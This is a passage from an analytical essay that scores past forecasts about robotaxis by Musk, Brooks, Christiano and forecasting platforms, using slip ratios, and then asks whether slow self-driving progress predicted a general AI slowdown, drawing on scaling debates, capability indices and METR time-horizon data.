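| Anywhere | Musk, April 2019 | A million cars that need no attention | 2020 | None |
| Anywhere | Musk, July 2020 | Level 5 | 2020 | Missed |
| Anywhere | Musk, December 2020 | Full autonomy | 2021 | Missed |

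Every forecast that cars would be able to drive themselves anywhere failed, while forecasts for single areas have a mixed record that has improved lately. But Waymo's recent targets were easier to meet because it set them less than two years ahead, for a service that already worked. Even the 60 Teslas in Austin would have had an employee in the passenger seat.

Musk's April 2019 forecast contained two claims. The first was that a million cars would need nobody's attention, which would require them to be able to drive anywhere. The second, according to *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020*, was that Tesla robotaxis would be running in 2020, though not everywhere, because some regulators wouldn't have approved them yet. A handful of cars in one town would have made the second claim true.

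Brooks replied on Twitter that on 31 December 2020 people should count the Tesla taxis that had no safety driver, ran on ordinary streets, and took paying members of the public where they wanted to go. He correctly predicted that there would be none. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, said he would eat the cars if a million Tesla robotaxis were on the road in 2020, and offered Brooks half, which Brooks accepted. Nobody took the other side, so this was more of a joke than a wager, but Brooks had fixed his terms well over a year in advance, which few others in the debate did.

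Brooks also keeps a list of forecasts that executives had made by 2017. In January 2021, he found that 12 of 21 had passed their dates without coming true. His 2026 scorecard lists 20 forecasts, 18 of them due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true. His strict definitions may partly explain this, because he doesn't count a robotaxi as driverless if it can request human help.

### Error in years and the slip ratio

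The simplest measure of slippage is the error in years, meaning the actual date minus the predicted date. Christiano's error was about 2.6 years. If the event hasn't happened yet, we know only the minimum error. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (June 2026) reported that Musk was still missing his target dates for unsupervised driving, so his December 2015 forecast was by then off by at least eight and a half years.

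An error of two years is worse in a three-year forecast than in a ten-year one. Christiano's forecast allowed a little over seven years, and the actual time was about ten. Musk's allowed two years, and more than ten have passed.

The other measure, the slip ratio, uses two forecasts of the same thing and doesn't require it to have happened:

slip ratio = (later predicted date − earlier predicted date) / time between the two forecasts

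A ratio of 0 means the forecast date did not change, while a ratio of 1 means it moved back by a year every year and so never came nearer. Manuela Veloso, who headed machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, gave an example of the latter in the International Institute for Analytics' *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*. She said that when she arrived in the mid-1980s, everyone expected autonomous vehicles soon, and that thirty years later they still did.

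In December 2015, Musk predicted that cars would be able to drive themselves anywhere by the end of 2017. In December 2020, he predicted 2021. If he meant the end of that year, his date had slipped four years in five years, a ratio of 0.8. The predicted wait had shrunk from two years to one, and at that rate it would have reached zero in December 2025. It didn't, so a ratio below 1 does not guarantee that a technology is about to arrive. The ratio also fluctuates over short periods. Between July and December 2020, Musk's date slipped 12 months in five months, a ratio of 2.4.

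Urmson's forecast slipped even faster. In March 2018, he said the partners of his startup, Aurora, wanted the technology in about 2020 or 2021, and that this would mean tens of thousands of vehicles. A year later, he expected tens of thousands within five years, or by 2024, which was three or four years later than his first date. Even 2024 was too early, since Waymo, the largest American service, had only about 1,500 cars in May 2025.

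### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of them name a year before which he thinks something won't happen. The main ones about driverless cars were:

| Prediction | Brooks's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | No earlier than 2021 | No such lane |
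| Taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, but Brooks doesn't count it |
| Such services in ten major US cities, with the cars also used by drivers | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, without the shared use |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo had 15 markets in late 2026 |
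| Taxi service with free choice of stops, in a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | San Francisco by 2024, with reservations |
| Service on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Not yet |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not yet |

The date in the second row is from the 2026 scorecard. The 2021 scorecard lists 2022 for the same item. Brooks says he never changes his original text, so one of the two dates is presumably a copying mistake.

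A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. If half of the biggest cities don't get a service until 2060, Brooks will still have been right about 2028. Somebody who wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have a perfect score so far. Musk's dates can be wrong only by being too early, so the sceptic automatically looks better when a technology takes a long time. Brooks deserves more credit than this implies, because some of his dates were close to what happened. Ten cities no earlier than 2025 was a good guess in 2018, at least for ordinary robotaxi services.

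His clearest mistake was his forecast for a taxi service that let riders choose their stops freely. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. But he noted that Waymo was more restrictive than a human driver about where it picked him up and dropped him off, and that people were still helping the cars remotely.

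Brooks has held the second objection since at least 2021, when he refused to count the service near Phoenix because Waymo had remote overseers and wouldn't say that each one watched more than one car. His definition is stricter than the industry's, but he has a good economic reason for it, since a taxi that needs a lot of human help may cost as much to run as one with a driver. His 2026 scorecard repeats a belief that the cars need help every few miles, though the California figures given earlier show one stop for remote assistance about every 205 miles. Cars may also get advice without stopping, but that would have to happen very often for his figure to be right.

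A commenter in calvinfo's Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. This doesn't quite answer Brooks, because disengagement counts from cars with safety drivers don't include the advice that remote staff give to empty cars.

Brooks was also wrong about how self-driving cars would be introduced. In 2019, he expected roads to change first, with cars communicating with each other, and he had thought reserved lanes were the safe way onto freeways. By April 2026, Waymo was taking passengers through ordinary traffic on Interstate 95 and two expressways in Miami, according to WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026).

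Sceptics' forecasts are easy to judge too early. In January 2024, soon after Cruise's crash, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that San Francisco's robotaxis had at first confounded sceptics, who were then vindicated when the authorities ordered cars off the streets. But the order applied to Cruise's cars, and Waymo kept operating. In his latest scorecard, Brooks himself thought Waymo had a good chance of meeting its promise to double its five cities in 2026, and it did so within eight weeks.

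### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic than Brooks, though much less so than Musk. In early 2016, he bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and under 50% by 2018.

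He lost. In July 2023, he thought only Phoenix clearly met the terms, with San Francisco close behind. Cruise also operated in several cities, but it had a waiting list, and many of its San Francisco users could ride only at night and in half of the city.

Looking back, Christiano thought the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The event didn't happen, but one failure can't show which probability was right. A failure was 2.25 times as likely if the right figure was 10% as if it was 60%, and only about 1.4 times as likely as if it was 35%. The dozen bets add no further evidence because they all depended on the same event.

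He also made a new forecast, with a median of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had raised this from two years within a minute of posting it, which he offered as a sign of how unstable the number was.

On 24 February 2026, Waymo opened its service to the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas. Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) gives the same count. Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities, so Waymo was operating in nine of those cities, or ten if San José counts separately from San Francisco. Nashville is also one of the 50, and Waymo opened there on 7 April, according to Blasting News' *Waymo lancia i robotaxi a Nashville in partnership con Lyft*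 (2026).

In these new cities, Waymo began by inviting people from a waiting list, as Pointer and Hauser describe for Nashville in *Waymo officially launches its first self-driving car rides across Nashville*. The date is later if "a member of the public" means anyone with the app. Miami opened to everyone in April and Nashville by the end of June, as Byrom (2026) reported in *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers*. Dallas followed on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa followed on 14 October, according to a second Waymo post with the same title.

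| What counts | When ten cities qualified |
|---|---|
| Any ten metropolitan areas, invited riders included | 24 February 2026 |
| Ten of the 50 largest cities, invited riders included, San José counted separately | 24 February 2026 |
| The same, with San José counted as part of the San Francisco area | 7 April 2026 |
| Ten of the 50 largest cities, open to anyone | By 14 October 2026 |

Christiano's second forecast was therefore between one and nine months too early, much more accurate than his first. By 2023 he had more evidence, because he could extrapolate from working services. Someone had also asked whether he would accept even odds on July 2028 for the original bet, and he said yes. He would have won that bet more than two years before the deadline.

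The ambiguity over invited riders in these bets also affects published launch dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) dates San Francisco's service from 2022, while EVMagz dates the launch to 2024, when Waymo dropped its waiting list there. Using the later date adds two years to the apparent slippage.

Some of Christiano's bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He proposed measuring this by multiplying the share of days when the weather allows the cars to run by the share of commutes that start and end in the operating area. A service that ran on 95% of days and covered 60% of commutes would just pass, at 57%. His median forecast for ten cities meeting this standard was three and a half years, or about January 2027. Waymo will probably miss that date. Its Texas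 services opened in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026), while Houston covers more than 600 square miles.

Waymo also paused its San Antonio service for part of 2026 while it trained its cars to detect floodwater, and resumed in September, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

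### Forecasting platforms

Individual forecasters change their wording from year to year, which makes their slippage hard to measure, but forecasting platforms can keep the same question open for years. *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* by isinlorcasens (2020) has been open since September 2020 on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts. On 23 November 2025, the combined forecasts were 20 October 2026 for any service, 4 December 2026 for Waymo and 7 June 2027 for Tesla.

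Ten months earlier, Metaculus had displayed 17 July 2026 and 8 May 2028 for the same question. If the first date was also for any service, the forecast slipped by about three months over those ten months, a ratio of 0.3. The predicted wait would then have shortened by about seven months, unlike the wait Veloso described.

Other forecasting questions were about how far Waymo would expand by a fixed date. The median answer to Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024) was 4.1 states in November 2024 and 4.4 a year later. The five cities that Brooks lists for the end of 2025 are in four states.

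Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave probabilities for how many of the 50 largest US metropolitan areas Waymo would serve at the end of 2026 (*How many top-50 US metros will Waymo serve*). A service with a waiting list could count.

| Metropolitan areas served | September 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 33% | 27% |
| 9 to 16 | 42% | 40% |
| 17 to 24 | 14% | 21% |
| 25 or more | 10% | 13% |

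Waymo had 15 markets in early December 2026, which was in the range that traders had thought most likely. The traders did better than the executives of 2017, but they had no product to sell and were predicting two years ahead for a company with a working service.

In November 2024, traders on the question *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* gave a 73% chance that at least ten cities would have driverless taxis open to anyone on 1 January 2025. With less than two months to go, much of their doubt was probably about what counted, even though the question was carefully worded. Its terms excluded cars with a remote human driver and any service that still restricted who could sign up.

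The longer-range forecasts on Metaculus are cautious. In November 2025, the median forecast was that robotaxis or private driverless cars would be available to 5% of Americans in October 2028, 10% in December 2030 and 20% in May 2034. Only 12 people had answered, so these dates deserve little weight. They do illustrate that a company can open in many cities long before most people can use its cars.

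### Why the dates were wrong

Optimism, the usual explanation for the slipped dates, fits some forecasters much better than others. Nearly everyone Christiano consulted thought that even odds for 2023 were too generous, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said those odds seemed crazy. This is a small sample of one man's contacts, but it suggests that the published forecasts came disproportionately from the most confident people, because newspapers have little reason to quote an engineer who says that something will probably take more than seven years.

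Executives also had reasons to announce early dates whether or not they believed them. Brooks says that Musk's predictions pumped up Tesla's share price. Tesla was also selling the software in advance, to some customers for more than $10,000, and its lawyers later argued in court that the "self-driving" part was merely aspirational, according to Jalopnik. Such announcements don't reliably show what the company's engineers expected, so a missed date is weak evidence that the engineering went worse than they had planned.

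Technical difficulty must explain a good part of the rest. Brooks wrote in 2021 that the long tail had delayed the cars even before the problems he had warned about came up, and that some of the trouble was with fairly common aspects of city and freeway driving. Urmson's revised forecast also suggests technical difficulty. He knew the technology as well as anyone, and between 2018 and 2019 he moved his date back by three or four years, before the pandemic and without a rule change that would explain it.

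Regulation explains less of the delay than companies sometimes implied. It did hold Waymo up in California and New York, but Tesla's missed dates were for cars that could drive themselves, and a company can show regulators such a car before it has permission to sell rides in it. Brooks notes that Waymo and Zoox have long satisfied the regulators that Tesla still has to convince. According to *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*, Tesla itself has said that full autonomy depends on both regulatory approval and reliability far beyond a human driver's, shown over billions of miles.

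Christiano calls the pandemic a major setback for ride hailing, but Brooks won't accept it as an excuse for missed forecasts, because something unexpected always happens and a forecaster should allow for that. Brooks is right about how to score a forecast, but if we want to know how fast the technology improved, it matters that few people wanted to share a car that year. The pandemic is no excuse for forecasts whose dates had already passed by the end of 2019, including three of Musk's.

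Accidents may have mattered most for Christiano's bet. By the summer of 2023, Cruise had started service in San Francisco, Austin, Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, and had announced Miami and Nashville. Its crash that October stopped the whole service. Waymo has since opened in all seven cities, but it took until April 2026. If Cruise had carried on, ten cities might well have had driverless service a year or more earlier. But Cruise's driverless cars had been having crashes all year, so the accident was partly a sign that the technology wasn't ready for ten cities.

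### Missed dates and the speed of progress

A forecast can be wrong by many years even if progress never slows. Suppose a team gains one nine of reliability every two and a half years, about the pace Karpathy remembered at Tesla. Its manager thinks the car needs four nines and promises it in ten years. The car turns out to need six, so it arrives five years late.

Even a slip ratio of 1 is compatible with steady progress. Suppose that each time the team gains a nine of reliability, it discovers that the car will need one more than anybody had thought. Deployment then stays equally far away, even though failures per mile fall tenfold every two and a half years. Researchers could tell whether progress had slowed only by measuring the failure rate itself.

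A company can also meet its dates while its growth slows. Waymo doubled its number of cities ten months before its deadline. But the UA.News article *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report from early December 2026, gives a figure of more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Waymo had reported the same figure in the spring, and would have to double it within a month to reach its target for the year.

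## What the evidence was taken to say about AI in general

Late cars and failed startups mattered to people outside the car industry because some of them treated driving as a test of AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies put a huge amount of money, talent and data into self-driving cars.
2. The returns to that effort shrank.
3. Driving is typical of the jobs that people want AI to do.
4. Progress in AI will therefore slow down.

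Few people who predicted a slowdown relied on every step of the argument. Almost nobody disputes the first step. Karpathy's recollection that each additional nine of reliability took the same amount of work counts against the second, at least in its strongest form. Christiano disputes the third. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputes the fourth, because shrinking returns don't slow progress if effort grows fast enough.

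The conclusion also mixes claims about capability, reliability and deployment. Capability means the hardest task a system can sometimes do, reliability means how rarely it fails, and deployment means how much people use it. A self-driving car gains capability when it learns to handle a new kind of junction, and reliability when it makes half as many mistakes at junctions. Launching the car in ten more cities increases deployment. Self-driving cars were disappointing in all three respects in 2020, so there seemed little need to separate them.

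### Warnings of a slowdown around 2020

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, based his warning on the cost of computing. Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says* quotes him as saying in July 2019 that Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of the computing they could afford for a single experiment, though he still saw gains from adding more. That December he told Wired that the field would eventually "hit the wall", and that in many ways it already had. The leading experiments cost millions of dollars, their cost was rising tenfold a year, and he thought nobody could afford hundreds of millions.

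At that rate, experiments would have cost $100 million by about the end of 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4, released that March, had cost more than $100 million to train. Pesenti was probably right that costs couldn't keep growing tenfold a year, but he badly underestimated what companies would pay.

In January 2020, the BBC's *Researchers* collected similar opinions. Verena Rieser, who studied conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, described "a general feeling of plateau", and Gary Marcus said people were realising that current techniques could only go so far. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said much recent progress had come from more data and computing, an approach he thought wouldn't suit every problem. Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind disagreed, saying researchers were only scratching the surface, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge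 thought AI was still in its "wonder years".

These were impressions, and nobody in the article offered a measurement. They were not based on the problems with self-driving cars, and the BBC even listed driving among the tasks that machines had mastered.

Cross gave a fuller explanation that June. He wrote that some of AI's problems were practical. Data was often missing or misleading, computing was expensive, and large organisations are slow to adopt anything new. These problems slowed AI's adoption, he wrote, but didn't necessarily reduce its potential. His example of a failed forecast also concerned adoption. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but four years later there was still a worldwide shortage of them.

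Cross thought the deeper problem was that machine learning finds patterns but struggles to reason, generalise or use common sense, so it can go badly wrong when something unexpected happens. He said this was why self-driving cars might never arrive, and he expected it to limit how useful chatbots could become. A companion article, The Economist's *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020), predicted that people would slow progress further, but that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, was unlikely.

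If one weakness was holding back both cars and chatbots, we would expect them to improve together. ChatGPT became hugely popular within months of its launch in November 2022, while robotaxis were still running in only a few places. Chatbots could succeed while making mistakes that would have kept a car off the road. Cross had allowed for "another breakthrough", and large language models could reasonably be counted as one.

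Rodney Brooks argued from cars to AI. In his 2019 post about Urmson's forecasts, he wrote that a car doesn't need general human intelligence, but that self-driving is "a lower bound on human level intelligence". If self-driving was 30 to 50 years away, a machine that could do everything a person can do would be at least as far away. This argument doesn't depend on driving being a typical task, only on it being something people can do. But it can't be used to predict how fast AI will improve at other tasks, and a machine could be better than people at mathematics, programming and law long before it could drive in a snowstorm.

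### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 appeared on 28 May 2020, the day before Hutson's report in *Science*. The model could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that GPT-3's results were much more important than most researchers realised. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly intelligent behaviour just by training larger networks on more data. Gwern had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, making further growth hard to justify, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss was still falling along the same power law.

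Gwern didn't deny that returns were diminishing. In an extrapolation he himself called irresponsible, he estimated that predicting text as well as a person would take 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3, at a cost of roughly $10 trillion in 2020. If costs kept falling at the rate Hernandez and Brown had measured, the price would drop to about $1 billion by 2038. He disagreed with Pesenti about how much people would be willing to pay. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost around $5 million, which was a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little compared with the Manhattan Project or a particle collider, so another hundredfold increase looked affordable to him.

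Critics often made the long-tail argument that only real generalisation and reasoning could deal with all the rare situations in driving or language. Gwern replied that, if so, a model that did deal with them must have learned to generalise and reason. He thought training could force a network to do this because, once it has learned the easy patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by getting the harder ones right.

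Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who likes ice cream. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" sounds obviously wrong to any reader, but getting every pronoun right would improve its average score by less than 0.02 bits per character. The last small reductions in loss could therefore matter most. Driving curves are hard to trust for the same reason, since a rare disaster barely changes the average. Gwern saw this as a reason to keep training, and a safety engineer would also be right to see it as a reason not to rely on the average. But Gwern's argument works only if the training data contains enough of the rare cases.

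One of his calculations seems to contain a mistake. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that scaling had roughly halved the loss. The first figure uses base-two logarithms, while the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3, so the reduction was about 25%. This makes GPT-3's new abilities more surprising, because they came with a smaller improvement in loss than he thought.

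nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked on language processing and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, thought GPT-3 was a disappointment. GPT-2 had shown that making this kind of network much bigger produced surprising abilities. By 2020 everyone knew that, and GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. He also doubted that it was learning much from its prompts. In one chart of results on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the model did better with one example than with none, but further examples added little.

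In the discussion under his post, nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3's loss fell smoothly with size but its results on particular tasks were much less regular. On at least five of six reading tests, results had mostly levelled off by the largest model, which still did worse than models trained for the task. One reader answered that the GPT-2 paper had predicted wider abilities from scaling, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued but didn't think this was very informative. He also didn't think prompting was a useful way to work, since a few days spent preparing labelled examples would give better results.

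He was wrong to expect that people would always prefer to train a model for each task, since most people who use AI today type instructions to a general model. But his doubts about the raw model had some basis, because ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Most of the ability came from scaling, but turning the model into a product took more work.

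### The same argument in 2022 and 2024

A first-year doctoral student made a more technical case for a slowdown in 2022, in *We have achieved noob gains in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum. "Noob gains" are the quick improvements that people make when they start lifting weights. The student argued that AI had made similar one-off gains as researchers learned to use graphics processors well. The main inventions behind these gains, such as the transformer (the network design used in GPT-3) and ways of splitting a large model across many processors, dated from 2018 or earlier. Since then, companies had mostly scaled up the same methods. The largest training runs cost around $10 million and chips were improving more slowly, so the student argued that nobody could make models a thousand times larger again.

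Gwern disagreed that progress had slowed, but restated the argument in a way its author called "spot on". In this version, companies had been drawing on cheap computing power that had accumulated before anyone knew how to use it. Once they had used it up, progress would again depend on new ideas, which come unpredictably.

Another commenter objected that if a few old ideas had been enough for years of progress, then progress needs fewer new ideas than people assume, and a single new one might be enough for several more years. The shortage of ideas therefore makes the next advance less certain but also suggests that it would go further. The student later explained that "progress" in the post meant research innovations and that existing methods would still have many useful applications, so the post was compatible with rapid deployment.

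In May 2022, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling would keep working over the next two years and that programming tools, video generation and speech would improve. But he expected "no major progress in self-driving cars", however well robots and general-purpose models did, because a car's computer couldn't run the largest models and the public would demand extremely high reliability. He also thought the established companies were too cautious and too attached to their existing hardware.

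He was very confident about scaling, yet he expected very little progress in self-driving cars. He evidently didn't think driving was typical of AI, so years of disappointing robotaxis wouldn't have changed his mind about the field. His low expectations for cars were also partly wrong. Waymo's weekly rides grew about fivefold in the year to May 2024, which was major progress, at least in deployment.

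The debate returned in late 2024. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, recommends an essay by the researchers Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on whether scaling had stopped working. No company had produced a convincing leap in the nearly two years since GPT-4, and many people expected the next gains to come from "inference scaling", or using more computing when a model answers a question instead of when it is trained. As with the student's post, even if one source of progress was running out, it didn't follow that overall progress would slow, because another source could replace it.

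### Whether driving is typical of AI

In July 2023, Christiano wrote about what he had learned from his lost bets. He had made them partly to test whether experts were too confident that present limits would last, so losing them was evidence against his general outlook.

He doesn't accept that driving is an easy problem that AI should have solved many years before software engineering. Evolution has made people extremely good at seeing and reacting quickly, so these abilities feel effortless, while science and engineering feel hard because people are bad at them. The order of difficulty may be different for machines, an idea known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If driving is as hard as being an engineer, or harder, then slow progress on self-driving cars is much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do engineering.

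He also thinks people put too much weight on one example, self-driving cars, when they conclude that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the main thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and check their work before anyone uses it. He adds that in many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as chances to fail.

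But he thought one lesson applied to all of machine learning, which is that "pretty good" is a long way from "actually good enough", and that people who look only at academic benchmarks will underestimate the distance. He had done so himself with cars, and made similar mistakes about machine learning before working in the field for years. He still thought it was very uncertain how long closing the gap would take.

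Christiano thinks sceptical forecasts now deserve slightly more trust. A calculation illustrates why the change should be modest. Suppose someone in 2016 gave equal weight to an optimistic view of technology that implied a 60% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023, and a sceptical view that implied 10%. Once the deadline passed without this happening, the weight on the sceptical view should rise from 50% to about 69%, a real change, but not enough to settle which view is right. Christiano reports that his other AI predictions over those seven years missed about equally often in both directions.

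He still gave a 30% chance to "transformative AI" by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. He noted an important difference from cars, which was that the people he knew in the car industry had thought 30% was too high for ten cities, while the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for transformative AI. His choice of whom to respect could have influenced that comparison.

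Other people think driving is a better guide to AI in general than Christiano does. A column in Communications of the ACM, written in August 2023 after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete, argued that however much data these systems train on, "there's always something new". This is true, but human drivers also meet new situations all their lives. The important question is how often a new situation causes a failure, and one incident isn't enough to estimate that.

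Karpathy made a stronger case in his October 2025 interview, saying that production software has the same gap between demonstration and product as self-driving cars. A mistake in a hobby program does no harm, but one in a large company's code could expose millions of people's personal details.

Whether Christiano or Karpathy is right depends largely on how many mistakes can be caught in time. If tests catch 99% of the mistakes in a model's code, only 1% of them reach users, which adds two nines of reliability. A driverless car's mistake at a junction can cause a crash before anyone can correct it. However, ordinary tests often miss security flaws, and an AI agent that works directly on a company's live systems may do damage before anyone can check its work. Programming with human review is therefore fairly similar to driver assistance but not to driverless cars, which unsupervised agents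 resemble much more closely.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that driving is still unsolved. That is correct if solving it means building a car that can drive anywhere without help. But progress on an unsolved problem can still be steady, so we can't infer from this whether returns have collapsed. Anyone who used it to argue for a general slowdown would also have to explain why AI has advanced so quickly at other tasks.

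### Capability since 2020

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The table gives the scores of some leading models from *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and a 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
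| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The score rose by about 9.5 points a year between the first two models, 11.5 between the next two and 16 between the last two. Choosing other models would change these rates somewhat, but Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index had risen considerably by December 2024, when people were asking whether progress had stopped, and it shows no general slowdown.

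Scores on single benchmarks have risen even faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions set by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. This was a large gain in capability, but the failure rate fell only from 99.5% to 37.3%, or about 0.4 of a nine. A system can therefore solve most of a benchmark that was nearly impossible for AI months earlier and still be far too unreliable to work alone.

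The computing needed for better results can still rise steeply. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on an earlier set of puzzles. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. That nearly halved the failures, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.13, compared with the 0.11 that Thompson and colleagues had measured for ImageNet. But the price of a given result then fell sharply, as it had in image recognition. ARC Prize first put the cheaper o3 run at about $20 a puzzle, and by 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could score 98% on the same type of puzzle for 52 cents each.

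Effort has also grown enormously. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of that pays for AI data centres. The record since 2020 is therefore compatible with the second step of the slowdown argument, that returns shrink, but the assumption that shrinking returns would soon slow progress was wrong.

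The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He could be right, because investment can't grow by 77% a year for long. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI, if it arrives this century. But the survey used a demanding definition, and the institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress.

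### The extra cost of reliability

The best evidence on reliability outside driving comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold rise between those models.

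METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the 50% measure but only about three hours on the 80% measure. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% thus cut the length of the task by a factor of at least five.

We can extend the type of curve METR uses through those two points to estimate how much shorter tasks might have to be for higher reliability. The curve is S-shaped, and the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length.

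| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | METR, lower bound |
| 80% | 3 hours | METR |
| 90% | 68 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | 4 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds | Extrapolated |

The last three rows are only illustrations. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and if the true 50% horizon is longer, the curve is flatter and the 99% figure is shorter. A few faulty tasks could also distort the results at high success rates. But the calculation roughly shows how a model can do two days' work impressively and still be a bad choice for a job where one failure in a hundred is too many. Christiano's distinction between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" applies to many uses of AI besides cars.

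This doesn't mean reliability has stalled. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon, the length of task models complete four times out of five, was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate it would grow from three hours to 16 in about ten months. Models would then complete 16-hour tasks four times out of five less than a year after they could complete them half the time. If horizons at every success rate grew at the same pace, each further nine of reliability on a task of fixed length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about 17 months.

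That would be a march of nines slightly faster than the one Karpathy remembered from Tesla, where each nine took 20 to 30 months. But while each nine would take the same amount of time, it wouldn't necessarily take the same amount of work, because spending on AI is growing so fast. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer usually has to be able to score the result.

### Slow deployment despite fast progress

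Better models don't automatically produce better or more widely used products. When a company automates one part of a job, the other parts soon limit how fast the whole job gets done. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of AI's effect on programmers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. Some of the extra code may have had little value, and people still had to review it, decide what to build and find users.

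McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found a similar gap in large companies. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Cross's practical explanation from 2020, that organisations take a long time to absorb new technology, has held up much better than his doubts about the technology.

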